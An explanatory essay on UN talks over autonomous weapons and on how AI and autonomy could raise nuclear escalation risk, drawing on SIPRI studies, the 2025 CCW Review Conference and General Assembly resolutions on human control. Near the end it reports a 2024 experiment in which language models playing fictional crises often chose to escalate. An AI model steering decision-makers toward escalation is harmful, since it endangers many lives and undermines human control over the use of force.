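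Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, also warns that as delegates concentrate on compliance with the law, the broader importance of human control in the use of force "risks being downplayed". The December draft supports this concern. It presents human judgement and control as necessary to comply with international law, and mentions ethics only as something to which people should have "due regard". The 2020 report gave legal, ethical and military reasons for control, but the draft relies almost entirely on the legal one. If machines one day apply the rules better than soldiers do, governments could argue that human control is no longer needed, even though the ethical argument for it would still hold.

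### The Review Conference and what follows

The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, had been pressing for progress. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and a second a year later, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. The second led to consultations in New York in May 2025. The United States supported the first two resolutions but voted against a third in late 2025. The resolutions are not binding, but they show how large a majority the consensus rule in Geneva can block. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026.

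The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. According to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 states wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

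Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, describes how the text was then weakened. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening delegates had put its main parts in square brackets to show they were still in dispute, and on Friday someone proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still contained a commitment to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both were gone by 3:30.

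Thoeni called the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Both views are reasonable. States now have a deadline and a text from the GGE to start from, which they did not have in 2019. But the mandate does not require them to restrict anything, and any state can still block the outcome in 2028.

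Løvold concludes that states serious about limits will have to pursue them outside the CCW. A group of willing governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines in this way, after the CCW had failed to agree on a ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could include the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty and would probably stay out of this one too, so it would not bind some of the countries most able to build the weapons.

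## How could autonomy and AI raise the risk of nuclear war?

Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin argue that a country may take dangerous steps to protect its nuclear weapons if it comes to fear that rivals could find and destroy them. Autonomous weapons with non-nuclear warheads could cause this fear even before they work well. Later events support much of the argument about fear, but the best-hidden weapons of the largest nuclear powers still look safe.

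### Why hidden weapons matter

According to the Rio paper, the UN talks had overlooked the subject because they dealt with harm to people in conventional wars.

The paper uses strategic stability in its narrow, Cold War sense, in which no country has reason to strike first or to build up its nuclear forces. This depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If two enemies can both retaliate, neither gains by striking first, and neither has to rush to launch, because its weapons will survive. In her slides, Peldán Carlsson adds that the capability must be credible and effective as well as survivable. Submarines with nuclear missiles are the surest way to have it because they are hard for an enemy to find and attack.

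Nuclear forces can use autonomy in two forms. "Autonomy at rest" is software that works only with data, such as programs for early warning, planning or defence against hackers. "Autonomy in motion" is found in machines that act in the physical world, such as an underwater drone that looks for submarines or a missile that steers around defences. Machine learning helps with both because it is good at finding patterns. It could help a warning system detect a launch, or let a drone search the deep sea, where it is hard for people to go or to control a vehicle remotely.

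All this could make a country more confident that its nuclear forces would survive, but the same equipment can make its rivals less confident that theirs would.

### From better sensors to a higher alert

If one of two nuclear-armed rivals sends out a fleet of cheap autonomous vessels that can follow submarines, and buys conventional missiles accurate enough to destroy launchers on land, the other country can no longer be sure of keeping enough weapons to retaliate. It has to plan for losing them in a conventional war, even though its rival has not added any nuclear weapons.

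Specialists call this overlap between conventional and nuclear forces "entanglement". It also arises when the two share equipment. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer give examples in a 2025 paper for SIPRI, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. If an enemy disabled such equipment in a conventional war, the owner might think a nuclear attack was coming.

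The Rio paper describes several ways the threatened country could respond. The country could threaten to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, as the United States and Russia had both indicated they might. It could rush AI into service without proper testing, or build more nuclear weapons, which Russian analysts had discussed in response to an American plan to stay ahead through AI. It could drop a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which only China and India had made, or put its forces on higher alert. It could also automate retaliation. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin thought this unlikely because a malfunction would be disastrous, but the Soviet Union had explored the idea.

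Each response gives the first country new reasons to be afraid. A higher alert level also leaves both sides less time to check whether an attack is real.

The new weapons could raise the risk even if they do not work, because governments act on what they believe their rivals can do. AI is unusually hard to judge from outside. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how well its drones steer themselves. A country might therefore expand its arsenal to counter an ability that its rival never acquires. This is plausible but difficult to test, because governments seldom explain exactly why they want more weapons.

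### Accident, misreading and choice

Escalation means that a conflict becomes more intense or spreads. The slides distinguish three kinds, which Boulanin and colleagues define in the June 2020 nuclear report.

| Kind of escalation | What happens | How AI could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | An unplanned event, such as a malfunction, makes the conflict worse | Warning software reports an attack that is not taking place |
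| Inadvertent | A state acts on purpose but does not foresee that its enemy will see a line crossed | The enemy mistakes a surveillance drone for an armed one |
| Deliberate | A state chooses to cross the line | Software predicts an attack, and the government strikes first |

One participant in the workshops for the nuclear report devised a scenario of inadvertent escalation. A non-nuclear ally of the United States loses control of an underwater surveillance drone and tells nobody. Russian sensors near the naval base at Murmansk detect the drone but cannot identify it. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert, and the United States notices and does the same.

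The participants also discussed a modern version of the 1983 false alarm, in which the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to report an apparent American attack. Some feared that officers would trust a machine-learning system too much to act as Petrov did. A Russian expert replied that such alarms "actually happen all the time" and that nuclear powers check one warning system against another. Others doubted that a poorer or more frightened state would take the same care.

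Participants agreed more widely that software could not reliably predict a nuclear attack. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so engineers would have to train the program on war games, which carry their designers' assumptions. The participants found it hard to believe that a government would launch a first strike on a program's prediction alone. They thought it more credible that a state losing a conventional war would turn to nuclear weapons, and in that case AI would be only one cause of the state's weakness.

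Peldán Carlsson wrote similarly in her slides that autonomy in weapons "alone is not enough to trigger escalation". The nuclear report names political tension, poor communication and unclear signals as factors at least as important. It also gives two cases in which a confrontation stayed limited. In December 2016 China seized an American underwater drone and returned it about a week later, with little damage to relations. In February 2019 India and Pakistan bombed each other's territory, reportedly without changing the alert status of their nuclear weapons.

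The drone case could mean that uncrewed machines make escalation either less likely or more likely. No one dies when a machine is lost, so a government can more easily stay calm. But a government may also send machines to places where it would never send a crew, and the slides list a lower threshold for war among the dangers.

### When AI could make war less likely

According to the slides, AI could also have a stabilising effect by strengthening mutual vulnerability, in which each side knows that the other can retaliate, and by preparing leaders better for a crisis. Boulanin and colleagues write that better warning systems could give leaders a clearer picture of events, and that software that predicts faults could prevent malfunctions in nuclear forces. They add that unmanned submarines and manoeuvrable missiles could make retaliation more certain, and that AI could analyse satellite images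 and trade data to check whether countries are complying with arms control treaties.

The risk depends largely on who gets the technology. If a weaker power uses it to protect its arsenal, the two sides become more equal and neither has much to gain from a first strike. If the stronger power uses it to hunt for that arsenal, the two sides become less equal. The effect is harder to work out when three countries watch one another, as China, Russia and the United States do.

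### What the UN talks could contribute

Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin accepted that nuclear stability was outside the mandate of the GGE, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, but they saw three ways the group could help. Its discussions could correct exaggerated ideas about the technology, so that governments would not base nuclear policy on capabilities that did not exist. States could explain to the group how they test AI for safety, which might discourage others from using it too early. And the group's work on human control could suggest limits for AI in nuclear command.

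The first two proposals address the problem of perception directly and require no new treaty, but they depend on states being open about military technology. A country that wants to deter its enemies may prefer that they overestimate its technology. States have gone further on the third proposal elsewhere, as the main promises to keep people in charge of nuclear launches came from individual governments and a summit on military AI.

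### What nuclear-armed states were planning in 2020

The nuclear report was the last product of a two-year SIPRI project. Boulanin and colleagues collected official documents and technical publications from eight countries, leaving out Israel because it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. They also drew on workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, each about its own region, and a fourth in New York that brought the regions together. This gave the report a wider range of views than most earlier work, much of which was Western and abstract.

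They found that all eight countries had made AI a priority, but hardly any had explained how they would use it in their nuclear forces. The United States had published the most detailed military plans, and China and Russia were pursuing much the same capabilities. France and Britain had only begun to set out their military plans. India's published policy put civilian uses first, while Pakistan had little beyond general goals for competitiveness.

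For North Korea, the study had to rely on signs such as university papers about detecting hackers and helping robots avoid obstacles. This is a weakness, because workshop participants repeatedly named North Korea as a country that might adopt AI carelessly, and no North Korean took part in the project. The participants' claims about its intentions were largely guesswork.

The authors acknowledged that they therefore had too little evidence about plans to determine AI's overall effect on nuclear risk. They could describe how a crisis might develop but could not estimate how likely it was.

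### The remedies it proposed

Many of the proposals in the nuclear report build on methods that existed before machine learning. Warning systems should be kept separate from launch systems, so that a false alarm cannot start a war by itself. No government should decide to launch based on a single source. Different sensors should be checked against one another, and if they use machine learning, engineers should train their programs on different data so that they are less likely to all make the same mistake. Operators also need training, since evidence repeated in the study shows that people supervise machines badly.

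The political proposals are harder to carry out. Boulanin and colleagues wanted every nuclear power to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, although some Russian and American participants disagreed. They also wanted Russia and the United States to take their weapons off high alert, but considered this unrealistic at the time. Smaller steps included publishing military AI policies, naming an official other governments could contact, and warning rivals about exercises that might look threatening.

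Most participants thought it was too early for a treaty on military AI, but all were uneasy about fully automated nuclear command. The paper suggested that states could agree to ban it. Compliance would be hard to check, because inspectors would have to read the code that controls a country's nuclear weapons.

### How the argument has held up

The report wrongly predicted that the latest advances in machine learning and autonomy would take "many years, if not decades" to become military capabilities. Within about five years, Ukraine had used drones with AI to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and a radar that gives warning of nuclear attack, according to Chernavskikh and Palayer. By 2026 the American military was using AI to help select targets in Iran.

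Ukraine's strikes on parts of Russia's nuclear arsenal are the clearest example so far of the entanglement that the Rio paper described, because a country without nuclear weapons carried them out with conventional drones. Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 gave more weight to air attacks, explicitly including drones, as a reason for using nuclear weapons. This is close to the policy change that Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin feared. But Russia did not respond to the strikes with nuclear weapons, which supports the judgement that autonomy alone does not cause escalation. This is only one case, and Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so the strikes never threatened its ability to retaliate.

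Some people doubt that AI will make nuclear forces easy to destroy. The nuclear report had already noted that naval experts regarded the idea of a transparent ocean, where submarines can't hide, with "extreme scepticism". The ocean is vast, and seawater weakens and distorts the signals that sensors need. Autonomous vessels would be more useful in narrow waters that submarines have to pass through, which could worry countries with only a few nuclear-armed submarines, such as China, India, France and Britain.

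The newer SIPRI paper comes to a similar conclusion about whole arsenals. In the near term, the most advanced nuclear powers will probably keep enough weapons to retaliate, while smaller arsenals such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. The Rio paper's general warning therefore applies more to smaller powers than to Russia or the United States, which remain very unlikely to be disarmed by a surprise attack.

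Chernavskikh and Palayer think China is expanding its nuclear forces partly because it doubts they could survive America's advanced conventional weapons, which are likely to become more autonomous. This fits the Rio paper's claim that belief can start an arms race. But it is unclear how much of the expansion is due to AI, since accurate missiles and missile defences would worry China anyway.

The 2025 paper also pays more attention to software that advises commanders. The 2020 study covered such software but considered only narrow AI built for particular tasks. General-purpose models bring a different danger, because they converse fluently and so can seem to understand more than they do. They may be poor at judging whether an enemy means to attack, even if they are good at calculating where a missile will land.

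Chernavskikh and Palayer also cite a 2024 experiment in which language models playing out fictional crises often chose to escalate. Models have changed a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence about those of late 2026. But advice that nobody has time to question is a problem whichever model gives it. If every report that reaches a president has passed through the same software, the president can make the final decision and still have little control over it, like the operator who approves each target without thinking.

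### What governments have promised

Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to SIPRI. France, Britain and the United States set out principles on this in a joint 2022 paper. On 16 November 2024 China and the United States affirmed they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Russia has made no equally clear pledge, although the 2020 study found statements suggesting that its leaders valued having a person in the loop.

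The Chinese and American promises cover only the decision itself. France and Britain go further, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which should include the warnings and analysis that reach a leader beforehand. Only this broader wording addresses the danger that AI shapes the decision through that information.

In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues judged the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, to be the only suitable UN forum for the subject. Five years later, a text on the subject came from that committee. Mexico proposed it, according to a UN transcript in which Egypt thanked Mexico for doing so. The General Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23. It deals with the risks of building AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons and carry orders to them. The resolution,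 which is not legally binding, "demands" human control and oversight of these systems and urges nuclear powers to publish policies that guarantee it.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: France, Britain, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all nuclear weapons states voted against or abstained, so China must have abstained.

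Three governments that had promised human control thus opposed a resolution calling for it. One likely reason is that the resolution goes further than some of the promises. It covers whole command and communications systems, whereas a pledge about only the launch decision would leave a government free to automate every earlier step. It also calls on governments to publish their nuclear doctrine, which they prefer to keep vague.

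The United States has a wider objection to UN rules on AI. Its delegation said a separate resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. France and Britain did not oppose that resolution, which passed by 167 votes to 5, so they probably objected to the other one because it concerned nuclear weapons.

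According to *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, an analysis from the Indian think tank ORF, rivalry and uneven commitments limit what the resolution can achieve. The Assembly put the issue on its agenda again for 2026. Even a unanimous vote would not solve the verification problem that the 2020 study identified. A government can promise that a person will always make the decision, but its rivals cannot inspect the system and may prepare in case the promise is false.
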